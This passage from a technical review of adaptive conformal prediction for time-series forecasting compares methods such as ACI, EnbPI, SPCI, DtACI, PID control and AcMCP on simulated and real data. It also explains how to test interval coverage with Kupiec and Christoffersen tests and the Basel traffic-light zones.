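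When conditions do change, the best step size depends on how fast. At each time there is an ideal working alpha that would give the intended coverage. Gibbs and Candès analysed a model in which the environment moves between hidden states. If D is the average change in the ideal alpha from one forecast to the next, their bound on the error in coverage is lowest at

gamma = sqrt(2D).

A gamma of 0.005 is therefore right when the ideal alpha changes very slowly, by about 0.0000125 per forecast. If the ideal alpha changed by 0.001 per forecast, the formula would give a gamma of about 0.045. Nobody knows this rate, D, in advance, so the formula is mainly useful for showing that faster change calls for larger steps.

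The choice of gamma also depends on how strongly each forecast error carries over to the next. *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series* used simulations to find the gamma that gave the narrowest intervals on average. The best gamma was zero when there was no carry-over. It rose as the carry-over became stronger, then fell again when errors persisted for a very long time, because steadier intervals then mattered more than quick reactions.

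A good nonconformity score reduces the need to adapt. In stock market forecasts, Gibbs and Candès divided each error by the predicted volatility to make scores from calm and turbulent periods similar. When they used the raw errors instead, coverage swung much further from 90%, and a larger gamma only partly corrected this.

### Other ways to adapt

ACI sets the threshold to a quantile of past errors and changes which quantile it uses. Other methods change the errors, the threshold itself or the number of step sizes. The table lists the main methods.

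| Method | What it adjusts | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Recency weights | how much each past error counts | a limit on lost coverage that depends on how much conditions have changed |
| EnbPI | which past errors it uses | approximate coverage with enough data from a stable process |
| SPCI | a forecast of the next error's quantiles | approximate coverage with enough data and a good model of the errors |
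| AgACI | the weights on several copies of ACI | ACI's proof does not carry over |
| DtACI | the same weights, with more emphasis on recent results | a limit on losses over every period of a chosen length |
| PID control | the threshold itself | long-run coverage |
| AcMCP | the threshold at each horizon | long-run coverage at each horizon |

#### Recency weights

Weighted conformal prediction gives recent errors more influence than old ones. The user fixes the weights in advance and gives the new case a weight of 1, as if its error were infinite. The threshold is the smallest error at which the accumulated weight reaches 1 − alpha of the total. If all the weights are equal, this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

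Suppose each error's weight is 0.99 times that of the error one week later. Over a long history, the weights add up to about 100, so the method behaves roughly as if it had 99 calibration cases. If conditions changed 100 weeks ago, errors from before the change still carry about 36% of the weight. If errors are otherwise independent, coverage can fall by at most about 36 percentage points. Lowering the factor to 0.95 reduces this limit to about 0.6 points.

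The coverage level limits how quickly the weights can fall. With a factor of 0.95, the new case has at least 5% of the total weight, so every interval at 95% or above is infinite, however long the history is. A finite 99% interval requires a factor above 0.99.

Wang and Girolimetto warn that recency weights alone do not guarantee coverage. The general bound compares the whole series with versions in which the new case is swapped with an earlier one. *Predictive inference for time series* points out that such a swap can greatly alter a strongly dependent series, even if the process that generates it is stable. The bound may then be too loose to be useful.

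#### Refreshed residuals: EnbPI

Xu and Xie proposed ensemble batch prediction intervals (EnbPI) in *Conformal prediction for time series* (2020). The method fits many copies of the forecaster, each on a random resample of the past cases. For each past case, it averages the forecasts of the copies that did not use that case and records the residual, which is the signed difference between that average and the actual outcome. The method therefore doesn't need to set any data aside for calibration.

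As outcomes arrive, new residuals replace the oldest ones in a sliding window, and the window's quantiles determine the next interval without refitting the forecasters. Sabashvili lists three conditions for approximately correct coverage: the errors come from a stable process, their dependence fades quickly enough, and the forecaster becomes accurate as data accumulate. A modified version guarantees coverage for finite samples of exchangeable cases, but only at a level of 1 − 2 × alpha, so a user who requests 90% is guaranteed only 80%.

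If the series changes a lot, forecasters trained on earlier data become inaccurate. A short window of recent residuals can restore coverage, but the residuals are large and so the intervals are wide, as *Ensemble Conformalized Quantile Regression for Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) notes. A short window also limits the coverage level, since fifty residuals, for example, don't contain enough information about the tails for a 99% interval.

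#### Predicted residual quantiles: SPCI

EnbPI gives every residual in its window equal weight when it estimates the quantiles of the next one. But if demand has exceeded the forecast by about 30 units for three weeks in a row, it will probably do so again next week. *Sequential Predictive Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2022) shows that this equal weighting can make EnbPI's quantiles wrong when residuals depend on one another.

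Sequential predictive conformal inference (SPCI) instead uses quantile regression to estimate the quantiles of the next residual from the most recent residuals. After three weeks of high demand, it would move the whole interval upwards. Coverage approaches the stated level, even given the recent past, if the regression's estimates converge to the true quantiles as the data grow. The method therefore depends on the accuracy of a second model, which is harder to achieve at high coverage levels because few residuals lie in the tails.

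#### Several step sizes at once: AgACI and DtACI

A user who can't choose the step size gamma can run several copies of ACI with different values of gamma. Aggregated ACI (AgACI), from *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series*, takes a weighted average of their lower limits and another of their upper limits, giving more weight to copies whose limits have been closer to the right quantiles. *AdaptiveConformal* (2023), which describes an R package for these methods, explains that the two averages are separate, so a copy can have a large influence on one limit and little on the other.

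The proof of ACI's long-run coverage bound relies on adjusting each interval in response to its own misses. An averaged interval can miss when some of the copies being averaged do not, so the bound does not automatically apply to the average.

AgACI weights early results about as heavily as recent ones. If a series changes slowly for years and then breaks, the copies with small steps will have built up a strong record, and AgACI may be slow to shift weight away from them. Gibbs and Candès (2023) proposed dynamically tuned ACI (DtACI) to correct this. After each outcome, DtACI reduces each copy's weight according to its loss, then redistributes a small part of the total weight equally among all copies. A copy with large steps therefore always keeps some weight and can gain more quickly after a break.

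DtACI's guarantee concerns the quantile loss, the penalty used to fit quantile regression. Over any period of a chosen length, the method's total loss can't be much higher than that of the best working alpha for that period. This is more informative than an average over the whole sequence. The method adds two settings, but Gibbs and Candès recommend values that worked well in a wide variety of conditions.

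#### PID control

Engineers use proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers to hold a quantity at a target, such as a room's temperature at 20 degrees. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied this idea to prediction intervals in a three-part method that uses alpha as the target miss rate.

The proportional part, called quantile tracking, adjusts the threshold in the units of the forecast:

q(t+1) = q(t) + eta × (err(t) − alpha).

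The authors usually set the step size, eta, to a tenth of the largest recent score. The warehouse's largest recent error is 70 units, so eta is 7 units. A miss then adds 6.3 units to the half-width, and a hit subtracts 0.7. A run of misses widens the interval step by step but, unlike in ACI, never makes it infinite. However, the long-run guarantee requires errors to have an upper limit. If scores never exceed b in size and eta is fixed, the miss rate after T forecasts is within (b + eta)/(eta × T) of alpha. With errors of at most 140 units, this bound is 2.1 percentage points after 1,000 forecasts.

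The integral part adds a correction based on the total excess of misses since the start. This correction is small while the total is close to zero, but it can grow without limit as misses accumulate, until the interval is wide enough to contain the outcome. With this correction, the guarantee no longer requires an upper limit on the forecast errors.

The derivative part, called a scorecaster, is a second model that forecasts the next threshold. ACI can react only after a miss, but a scorecaster can widen the interval before periods when errors are usually large, such as the evening peak in electricity demand. Long-run coverage holds whatever the scorecaster predicts, as long as the integral part can outweigh it, but a poor scorecaster can still make the intervals unnecessarily wide.

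#### Several horizons and delayed feedback

A manager who forecasts demand 12 weeks ahead must wait 12 weeks to learn whether an interval contained actual demand. When conditions change, the manager has already issued the intervals for the next 12 weeks, and no adjustment can correct them.

The simplest solution is to run a separate copy of ACI for each horizon and update each copy when its outcomes arrive. *Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Step Ahead Time-Series Forecasting Online* (2024) does this without splitting the data. Wang and Girolimetto list no established long-run guarantee for the multi-step version, but *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) derives guarantees for outcomes that arrive late.

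The earlier proof still gives a bound when there is a delay, but a weaker one. Once the working alpha falls below zero, every new interval is infinite, but intervals the manager issued earlier can still miss. With a delay of h periods, the working alpha can therefore fall to −h × gamma instead of −gamma. For forecasts 12 weeks ahead, with a target of 0.1 and a gamma of 0.005, the largest possible excess of misses over 1,000 outcomes rises from 2.1 to 3.2 percentage points.

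Successive forecasts at long horizons also tend to have similar errors. Two 12-week forecasts issued a week apart, for example, share 11 weeks of unforeseen events. Wang and Hyndman's *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024) introduced autocorrelated multistep conformal prediction (AcMCP), which uses this similarity. It replaces the PID method's general scorecaster with one that predicts the next error from recent errors at the same horizon and from errors at shorter horizons. The aim is to narrow the intervals while keeping long-run coverage at each horizon.

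### The cost of strict control

Even when each interval has exactly a 90% chance of containing the outcome, the number of misses varies by chance. Over 10,000 independent forecasts, its standard deviation is 30. With ACI at a gamma of 0.005, the misses never exceed their expected number by more than 21, however long the sequence. ACI must therefore sometimes widen the intervals in response to chance misses, even when conditions haven't changed.

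Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, worked out how strictly a method can control the miss rate before its intervals become less accurate. They considered methods that keep the miss rate within a constant times T^(−b) of alpha on any data, so a larger b means stricter control. If b is at most 1/2, a method can meet this limit and still be as accurate as split conformal prediction on independent cases, up to a constant factor. If b is above 1/2, every such method must sometimes depart from the ideal interval, and the accumulated error grows faster. ACI with a fixed step has b = 1, the strictest case.

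One remedy is to shrink the steps over time, so that the threshold can settle at the right value on stable data. But with steps proportional to t^(−0.6), for example, the 10,000th step is 0.4% of the size of the first, so the method reacts very slowly to an abrupt change late in the series.

Gui and colleagues propose using split conformal prediction and overriding it only when the miss count is about to cross the limit. With a limit of 1/sqrt(T), the miss rate after 10,000 forecasts must be within 1 percentage point of alpha. That margin is more than three times the miss rate's natural standard deviation, so overrides would be rare on stable data. After a lasting change, though, the split conformal intervals could remain too narrow for a long time, and the method would have to keep using infinite intervals to force hits.

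Some users can't let the miss rate exceed its target, alpha, even temporarily. Liu (2026), in *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction*, describes an inspection line that predicts a list of possible faults for each part. If the list omits the true fault, it needs immediate correction. The line can pay for one correction per ten parts and can't spend future budget early. With an alpha of 0.1, the first nine prediction sets must therefore contain every possible outcome, because a single miss would exceed the budget. With an alpha of 0.01, the first 99 sets must do so.

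Liu proves that the extra width continues after this initial period, even for someone who knows the exact distribution of the scores. The smallest possible expected total of extra width grows with the logarithm of the number of forecasts if only the total at a known end date matters. It grows with the cube root if the expected total has to stay low at every date along the way, so making eight times as many forecasts doubles it. A hard limit is therefore worth imposing only if a temporary excess of misses would do real damage.

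### Using more information than hits and misses

ACI adjusts to a change only after its intervals miss outcomes, but users sometimes know the date of a change beforehand, such as when a market operator announces a new rule or a central bank publishes its meeting calendar. Li recommends restarting at the announced date. For users who care about the next interval, this means discarding the old errors and recalculating the threshold from the new ones. If the new errors are independent, the expected gap between actual and stated coverage shrinks in proportion to 1/sqrt(n), where n is the number of new errors, and no method can improve on that rate in the worst case. Li recommends restarting ACI instead if the user cares about the miss rate over a finished period.

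After a full restart, the user has no finite interval until enough new errors have been collected, and higher coverage levels require more of them. With weekly forecasts, the nine errors needed for a 90% interval take about two months to collect, and the 99 needed for a 99% interval take almost two years. If the announced change turns out to have no effect, the user has discarded good data. Among the nine real breaks Li studied, restarting ACI brought a detectable gain only at the one large break.

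When ACI uses absolute errors, it ignores their direction, so it can widen an interval but can't move its centre. Lade, J. and Kumar (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting*, simulated a series that jumped by 5 units while the forecaster stayed the same, which left its forecasts about 4 units too low. ACI then needed an average width of 8.67 to reach 90% coverage, while an interval with the right centre would have needed 3.43. Their method shifts the interval by an estimate of the recent average error, which reduced the width to 5.50. However, the correction made the Winkler score worse on all three real datasets they tested.

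Refitting the forecaster removes the bias from the forecasts themselves. If refitting isn't possible, calibrating on signed errors lets the interval shift as new errors replace those from before the jump.

Standard ACI also ignores the size of a miss, making the same adjustment whether demand is 1 unit above the interval or 200. *Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2025) makes the adjustment depend on how far the outcome was from the edge of the interval. Du, Luo and Aickelin (2026), in *Dynamic Dual-Feedback Conformal Inference for Time Series Forecasting*, add a second signal from the recent quantile of the scores, which damps the reaction to a single unusual outcome. This makes the intervals steadier, but the bound on the miss rate then includes a term that doesn't shrink with time. They consider the term small in practice and show how to limit it through the method's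 settings.

PID control also has several settings, and a controller that responds well to a sudden break may overreact in a calm period. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) therefore combines several controllers with different settings, much as AgACI and DtACI combine step sizes.

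## How the methods performed on simulated and real forecasts

The long-run guarantees in the previous section do not determine how wide the intervals become or how well coverage holds up in the weeks after a change, so researchers have to measure both on actual series of forecasts. Five comparisons published between 2021 and 2026 all used a coverage target of 90%. Their results differ on which method is best, largely because the data and the amount of feedback given to the methods varied between comparisons.

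### One step ahead, through a change in conditions

Gibbs and Candès first tested ACI on the volatility of share prices, measured as the square of each day's return. They forecast it with GARCH(1,1), a standard model in which tomorrow's volatility depends on today's volatility and return. Each day they refitted the model to the latest 1,250 trading days (about five years) and took the threshold from the errors over the same period. The comparison method was the same except that it kept alpha fixed at 0.1, while ACI adjusted it.

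They then averaged coverage over moving windows of 500 days. ACI's average coverage stayed within the range expected from chance if every interval had exactly a 90% probability of containing the outcome. Under that assumption, the standard deviation of a 500-day average is about 1.3 percentage points. With a fixed alpha, coverage drifted far from 90%. During the 2008 financial crisis, for example, the fixed method failed to cover the volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae.

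The published charts make the fixed method look worse than it usually was. Gibbs and Candès examined 12 stocks and charted four, which they picked because the fixed method clearly failed on them. ACI performed well on all 12. The charts also show coverage but not interval width, so readers can't tell how wide ACI's intervals had to become in 2008.

Their second dataset was the number of votes for Joe Biden in about 3,000 US counties in 2020. They reproduced the core of the method *The Washington Post* had used on election night, which applied conformalized quantile regression to county demographics such as age, income and education. They ordered the counties by time zone from east to west, and randomly within each zone. With a fixed alpha, coverage over 300 counties at a time dropped sharply around each change of time zone, while ACI stayed close to 90%. This ordering is simpler than the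 real election night, because it leaves out the late reporting of large urban counties and the fact that several counties can report at once.

Simulated data make it easier to see what affects a method's results. Stocker and colleagues generated 50 series of 900 periods from each of four processes. They fitted a linear autoregression, which forecasts each outcome from the previous ones, to the first 300 periods. They used the next 300 to calibrate and the last 300 to test. Three of the processes were stable, including one with clustered volatility. In the fourth, the average jumped by one standard deviation of the noise at the first test period, and they did not refit the autoregression.

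On the stable processes, every method covered about 90% of outcomes except a version of split conformal prediction that calibrates on blocks of two or three consecutive periods. Ordinary split conformal prediction had intervals about as narrow as those from ACI or recency weights, and EnbPI had the widest. The jump produced much clearer differences between the methods.

| Method | Coverage after the jump |
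|---|---|
| Split conformal, calibrated once | about 84% |
| Split conformal in blocks | 81% to 84% |
| Window of the last 50 calibration errors | 81% |
| Gradually declining recency weights | about 90% |
| ACI, with step sizes from 0.001 to 0.01 | about 90% |
| EnbPI | about 90% |

The window failed because it stayed fixed on the 50 errors from just before the jump. After 50 periods, a moving window would have contained only new errors.

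The published description doesn't explain all the successes. The declining weights also applied only to errors from before the jump, so they should have failed too. ACI with a step size of 0.001 could lower its working alpha by only about 0.02 over 300 periods, even if the miss rate stayed at 16%. That would widen an interval for normally distributed errors by about 6%, but restoring 90% coverage would require widening it by about 17%. Perhaps the code added new errors to the calibration set. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against relying on old errors than in favour of any particular remedy.

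### Several periods ahead

Sabashvili compared eight methods on more than 3,000 series of monthly sales from several countries, in sectors such as fashion, restaurants and electronics. Each method built 90% intervals for the next 12 months around forecasts from AutoARIMA, which automatically selects a linear model for each series. Sabashvili left all settings at their defaults.

Five methods reached 90% coverage: split conformal prediction with separate calibration for each horizon, ACI, AcMCP, the standard formula for normal errors, and the whole-series method with the Bonferroni correction. EnbPI, SPCI and the built-in conformal intervals of the Python library statsforecast covered less than 90%, and SPCI had the lowest coverage.

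Sabashvili then ranked the methods by Winkler score, which penalises both width and misses. Separate calibration, the textbook normal formula and ACI scored best, with no significant difference between them at first. On a larger collection of series, they finished in that order. The Bonferroni method ranked lower, but its intervals have to cover all 12 months at once.

These results show the order of the methods but not how far apart they are, because Sabashvili reports coverage only in a chart and the scores only as ranks. The methods also ran in two software libraries with separate versions of AutoARIMA, so some of the differences may come from the forecasts rather than the methods.

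The built-in intervals probably failed because they were calibrated on too few past errors. Manokhin (2026), in *pyconformal*, audited 13 software packages and found that statsforecast uses only two errors by default. No finite interval built from two errors can guarantee more than 67% coverage. Manokhin also ran the library on daily US births, Saugeen River flow and hourly electricity demand in Victoria, Australia. Its "90%" intervals covered 61% to 66% of outcomes with two errors and 79% to 82% with ten. Calibrating each horizon on all the errors known so far raised coverage to about 91% with the same point forecasts. Manokhin develops a competing package, but anyone can verify the limit for two errors from the rank formula.

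#### Electricity prices

Wang and Girolimetto studied much shorter horizons, using wholesale electricity prices in five Australian market regions in April 2026. The market operator supplied point forecasts without intervals. Every 15 minutes, each method produced 90% intervals for prices 15, 30, 45 and 60 minutes ahead, or about 2,400 intervals at each horizon. All the methods used signed errors to calibrate the two tails separately. Split conformal prediction used the latest two days of errors at each horizon (192 errors).

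The table shows the results for New South Wales, with widths and scores in Australian dollars per megawatt-hour.

| Method | Coverage | Mean width | Winkler score, all horizons | Winkler score, 15 minutes | Winkler score, 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 90.5% | 53.0 | 89.1 | 58.1 | 118.2 |
| Recency weights | 90.5% | 59.4 | 96.6 | 57.8 | 132.4 |
| ACI | 89.9% | 55.9 | 94.7 | 58.0 | 128.9 |
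| PID control | 89.0% | 52.8 | 94.5 | 44.8 | 147.3 |
| AcMCP | 88.9% | 47.2 | 90.2 | 56.4 | 121.4 |

The simplest method had the best overall score, but it was only 1% better than AcMCP, which had the narrowest intervals. PID control was by far the best at the 15-minute horizon and the worst at one hour. Wang and Girolimetto link this to its scorecaster, which they fitted separately at each horizon, so, unlike AcMCP, it could not use errors from shorter horizons.

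South Australia was harder to forecast, and intervals there were nearly twice as wide. Split conformal prediction covered only 87.5% of outcomes in that region, the lowest coverage of any method in any region. Recency weights covered 89.8% and had the best Winkler score there. AcMCP had the narrowest intervals in all five regions and the best score in Queensland, Tasmania and Victoria. One month of prices from linked markets is too little data to tell whether differences of 1% or 2% between methods are real.

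ACI issued infinite intervals in every region except New South Wales. Each tail had a target of 5%, and with 192 errors a tail's limit becomes infinite once its working alpha falls below 1/193. At a step size of 0.005, ten consecutive misses on the same side are enough to cause this, and a price spike lasting two and a half hours could produce them. Most of ACI's intervals had ordinary widths, but a single infinite interval makes both the mean width and the mean Winkler score infinite.

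### Fast and slow feedback

*Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals* (Oancea, 2026) compared seven methods at short and long horizons on 48 economic and financial series, including inflation in the 27 EU countries, US employment and share prices. Oancea trained each forecaster once and left it unchanged.

Strongly adaptive online conformal prediction (SAOCP) combines several copies of an adaptive method that run for different lengths of time. Oancea's own method, dynamic regime-aware conformal prediction (DRACP), gives more weight to past errors made under conditions like the current ones and adjusts the working alpha. Each rank in the table is a method's average position among the seven by Winkler score, where 1 is best.

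| Method | Mean coverage, one step ahead | Series with coverage below 80% | Rank, one step ahead | Rank, 12 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAOCP | 86.8% | 5 | 2.19 | 4.50 |
| DtACI (which Oancea calls FACI) | 88.3% | 0 | 2.73 | 3.33 |
| DRACP | 89.0% | 0 | 3.10 | 4.92 |
| ACI | 88.4% | 1 | 4.38 | 4.56 |
| PID control | 82.5% | 20 | 4.52 | 4.75 |
| Split conformal, recent errors | 84.1% | 16 | 5.52 | 3.05 |
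| Split conformal, calibrated once | 78.1% | 22 | 5.56 | 2.89 |

For forecasts one step ahead, the two versions of split conformal prediction had the worst scores. The version calibrated once covered 52% of outcomes on its worst series. Twelve steps ahead, both versions beat every adaptive method. At that horizon, each method's misses became known 11 periods later than they would one step ahead. The twelve-step result agrees with Sabashvili's finding for sales up to a year ahead.

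No method, however well it ranked, had adequate coverage 12 steps ahead. DRACP had the highest coverage at every horizon, but it covered only 84.2% of outcomes at that one. The 48 series are not independent tests, because 28 of them are European inflation rates that went through the same surge in 2021–2023.

Oancea's results also show that the preferred method can depend on the measure. SAOCP had the best average score one step ahead, but its coverage was below 85% on 20 series. A trader who is hurt by both wide intervals and misses might still prefer it. A central bank that publishes 90% intervals and has to defend that figure afterwards would probably prefer the wider intervals of DRACP or DtACI.

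### Why the same method passes one test and fails another

The researchers used the name "split conformal" for procedures that behave differently. Stocker and colleagues calibrated once and kept the same threshold for 300 periods, including through the jump. Sabashvili, and separately Wang and Girolimetto, kept adding recent errors, which is itself a simple form of adaptation. The length of the error history also affects how quickly a method adapts. Gibbs and Candès updated the errors of their fixed method every day, but they used a five-year history, so 50 turbulent days made up only 4% of it. Wang and Girolimetto's calibration set was fully replaced every two days.

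EnbPI had an easier task in the simulations than in the sales data. Stocker and colleagues tested it on one-step intervals around a linear forecaster, using mostly linear processes. Sabashvili tested it on intervals up to 12 months ahead for real sales. That paper describes EnbPI and SPCI without separate errors for each horizon. If the software used one-month errors for every horizon, the later intervals would have been too narrow. Horizon may not be the whole explanation, because Manokhin measured coverage of 89% for EnbPI and 85% for SPCI on simulated data with strongly autocorrelated errors, again with a target of 90%.

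### What results at 90% say about other levels

A ranking at 90% coverage may not hold at 99%, where some of the methods could not have produced finite intervals from the same data. If Wang and Girolimetto had requested 99% intervals, each tail would have had an alpha of 0.5%, which requires at least 199 errors for a finite interval. They had 192, so every split conformal interval would have been infinite. In Sabashvili's test, a finite 99% interval would need 99 monthly errors at each horizon, which is more than eight years of data.

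The tests were also too short to measure high coverage levels well. An accurate 99% interval would miss about three times in Stocker and colleagues' 300 test periods, and about five times in each 500-day window that Gibbs and Candès used.

A change in conditions also raises the miss rate by a larger factor at high coverage levels. If errors are normal, a forecast bias of about 0.6 standard deviations would cause the fall in coverage from 90% to 84% seen in the jump experiment. The same bias would raise the miss rate from 5% to about 9% for a 95% interval, and from 1% to about 2.5% for a 99% interval. The 99% interval would therefore miss about 2.5 times as often as stated, compared with 1.6 times for the 90% interval.

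Manokhin reports a few results at two coverage levels that show the same pattern. They come from the Python package conformal-tights, which omits the conformal correction when it has fewer than 1,414 training cases. On eight public datasets with 300 cases each, its intervals covered 80.6% of outcomes at a target of 90% and 84.8% at a target of 95%. They missed about twice as often as stated at 90% and three times as often at 95%. A software fault caused this, rather than a change in conditions, but a user should likewise not assume that a method a few points short at 90% will be nearly right at 99%.

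### Matching the method to the data

The table gives a reasonable starting point for each situation, for levels around 90%.

| Situation | Starting point | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stable conditions | split conformal prediction, with new errors added as they arrive | about 90% coverage on three stable simulated processes, without extra width |
| Changing conditions, with each outcome known before the next forecast | DtACI, or ACI with an updated calibration set | ACI's results on volatility and votes; no economic series below 80% with DtACI |
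| Forecasts many periods ahead | separate calibration for each horizon on a long error history | best Winkler scores on monthly sales and on economic series 12 steps ahead |
| Several short horizons with related errors | AcMCP | narrowest intervals in all five electricity regions |
| Errors whose size is predictable | any of these methods, with each error divided by its predicted size | Winkler score about 12% worse without this scaling in Oancea's test |

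When Oancea removed parts of DRACP one at a time, the Winkler score worsened by 11.9% without scaling and by 11.8% without the adjustment of alpha. The four kinds of weighting, which were the new part of the method, together contributed about 6%. Scaling mainly narrowed the intervals, while adjusting alpha mainly kept coverage close to 90%. A user can get most of the benefit by combining a scaled score with a simple feedback rule for alpha.

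Computing time is seldom a reason to reject a method. On a laptop, AcMCP took 28 seconds to process four weeks of quarter-hourly prices, and split conformal prediction took 2 seconds. After Wang and Girolimetto had run each method on the full history, adding an hour of new prices took about 0.05 seconds with either. EnbPI needs more computing time when the forecaster is slow to train, because it trains many copies of the forecaster.

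For the warehouse, the amount of feedback matters more. A manager who forecasts demand one week ahead gets only 52 outcomes a year, and ACI's limit on excess misses is very loose after so few. The manager would do better to start with split conformal prediction on the last year or two of errors, scaled for holiday weeks and recalculated every week. ACI is more attractive for a business with hourly or daily forecasts, provided staff know what to do when it returns an infinite interval.

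## Checking the intervals and reporting them

Users can check a coverage claim only against outcomes that weren't used in the calibration. They should therefore save each interval when they issue it and never replace it with one calculated from newer data. They also need a rule for gaps in the record. Under the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach*, for example, a day on which a bank can't calculate its loss limit counts as a miss.

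The first check is whether the program calculates the intervals correctly. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest pooling the calibration and test scores, shuffling them, taking the threshold from one part and measuring coverage on the other. Averaged over at least 100 repetitions, coverage should be close to the stated level. If it isn't, the program contains a mistake, such as using alpha where it needs 1 − alpha. Passing this check doesn't show that the intervals will work on future cases, because shuffling makes the scores exchangeable even when conditions have changed.

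### Counting the misses

If n forecasts are independent and each has a probability alpha of missing, the expected number of misses is n × alpha, with a standard deviation of sqrt(n × alpha × (1 − alpha)). For 250 forecasts at 90% coverage, the expected number is 25, with a standard deviation of about 5. At 99% coverage, it is 2.5, with a standard deviation of about 1.6.

The calibration set adds some variation. With a threshold calibrated once on 1,000 cases, the standard deviation of the 90% count rises only slightly, from 4.7 to 5.3. With 100 calibration cases it is almost 9, so 35 misses may have occurred only because the calibration errors happened to be small. Either way, the remedy is to recalibrate on more errors.

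The standard test of the count comes from Paul Kupiec, whose 1995 paper Ziggel, Berens and colleagues describe as one of the first formal tests of banks' loss limits. For x misses in n forecasts, the statistic is

2 × [x × ln(x/(n × alpha)) + (n − x) × ln((n − x)/(n × (1 − alpha)))].

The test statistic is zero when the observed miss rate equals alpha. If the true miss rate is alpha, the statistic exceeds 3.84 in about 5% of large samples. With 250 forecasts at 90% coverage, any count from 17 to 34 misses passes the test. At 99%, the passing range is 1 to 6 misses, and intervals with a true coverage of only 98% pass about three times in four.

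High coverage levels therefore take a long time to verify. The table shows how many independent forecasts a user needs to detect that the true miss rate is twice the stated one. It assumes a test with about a 5% chance of flagging accurate intervals and an 80% chance of flagging intervals that miss twice as often as stated.

| Stated level | True level | Forecasts needed | Misses that trigger the alarm | Time with daily forecasts | Time with weekly forecasts |
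|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 78 | 13 | 11 weeks | 1.5 years |
| 95% | 90% | about 170 | 14 | 6 months | 3.3 years |
| 99% | 98% | about 850 | 14 | 2.3 years | 16 years |

If intervals claimed to have 99% coverage actually have 98%, the user needs about 1,570 forecasts, or more than four years of daily data, to raise the chance of detecting the shortfall from 80% to 95%. A warehouse that forecasts weekly can't realistically verify a 99% claim for a single product.

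#### The bank supervisors' traffic light

Bank supervisors test 99% limits on only 250 trading days, so they use three zones instead of a single pass mark. Up to four misses is green, five to nine is amber, and ten or more is red. The table, calculated from figures in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Application guidance*, shows how often a bank would fall in each zone if its misses were independent.

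| True coverage | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 89.2% | 10.8% | under 0.1% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A bank that misses twice as often as it should still has a 44% chance of a green result. Flagging every bank with three or more misses would catch more of these banks, but it would also flag 46% of accurate ones. The Committee rejected a single threshold for this reason.

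In the amber zone, the multiplier that helps set the bank's capital requirement rises from 1.50 to between 1.70 and 1.92, depending on the count. In the red zone it is 2.00. Individual trading desks are allowed more misses. A desk must stop using the bank's own model for its capital requirement if it has more than 12 misses in a year at 99%, or more than 30 at 97.5%. Both limits are almost five times the expected number.

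Banks must also document and explain every miss, which is worth doing for any forecast. The Committee's list of causes includes positions missing from the system, a model that is too coarse, bad luck and a sudden change in the market. Ten misses from one market upheaval may call for a different response than ten misses with separate causes.

### When the total is right but the misses are bunched

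Suppose an electricity company issues 90% intervals for 250 consecutive days, and 25 outcomes fall outside them. The miss rate is exactly 10%, so Kupiec's statistic is zero. But when the record is divided into blocks of 50 days, some blocks have miss rates above 10% and others below.

| Days | Misses | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 2 | 96% |
| 51–100 | 1 | 98% |
| 101–150 (heatwave) | 18 | 64% |
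| 151–200 | 2 | 96% |
| 201–250 | 2 | 96% |

Each block should have 5 misses, give or take 2. A given block would have 10 or more by chance only about one time in 40, so 18 misses is a clear failure. The intervals were too narrow in the heatwave and too wide for the rest of the year.

A rolling window moves forward one forecast at a time, so it can catch a period of poor coverage that would be split between two separate blocks. Wang and Girolimetto used windows of 100 intervals, or 25 hours, for their electricity prices. Local coverage fluctuated considerably even though coverage over the whole month was close to 90%. Some fluctuation is normal. At 90% coverage, the share of 100 independent forecasts that fall inside their intervals has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and the worst of many windows will fall further below 90% than that.

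Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, objected that most researchers tested only the overall miss rate, even when the size of errors clearly varied over time. The paper's independence test compares the miss rate on days after a miss with the rate on days after a hit. Suppose 10 of the electricity company's misses came the day after another miss. The miss rate would then be 40% (10/25) after a miss and 6.7% (15/224) after a hit.

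To test the difference, the user calculates a log-likelihood by adding up ln(miss rate) for every miss and ln(1 − miss rate) for every hit. The result is −81.2 with a single miss rate for all days and −71.9 with separate rates. Twice the gap between these values is 18.6, far above the limit of 3.84. A combined test adds Kupiec's statistic to this one and uses a limit of 5.99.

Christoffersen and Pelletier (2003) warn that these tests have relatively little power in realistic small samples. At 99% coverage, misses are so rare that it may be better to look at them directly. An accurate method has about a 2.5% chance of missing on two consecutive days somewhere in a 250-day record, so even one such pair deserves an explanation.

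The independence test can also mislead at longer horizons, where overlapping forecasts have similar errors, so misses cluster even if the intervals are perfect. For weekly forecasts made twelve weeks ahead, testing every twelfth forecast removes most of the overlap but leaves only four or five test cases a year.

### Coverage by horizon, group and tail

Users should count misses separately at each horizon. Coverage of 96% one week ahead and 84% twelve weeks ahead averages 90%, but a manager who orders twelve weeks ahead needs the 84% figure.

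Forecasters should also check coverage within each group in which a miss would matter, such as holiday weeks. Angelopoulos and Bates summarise this check by the lowest coverage in any group. They also recommend grouping cases by the size of the prediction set (here, the width of the interval), so that the user doesn't have to choose categories beforehand. If the widest third of intervals covers 80% of outcomes and the narrowest third covers 97%, the score doesn't widen the intervals enough in difficult cases.

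The lowest coverage among several groups will usually be below the stated level by chance. With ten groups of 50 cases, all with a true coverage of 90%, the lowest observed coverage will typically be about 83%. Ten independent tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. It is best to decide in advance which groups matter and to confirm a surprising failure on new data.

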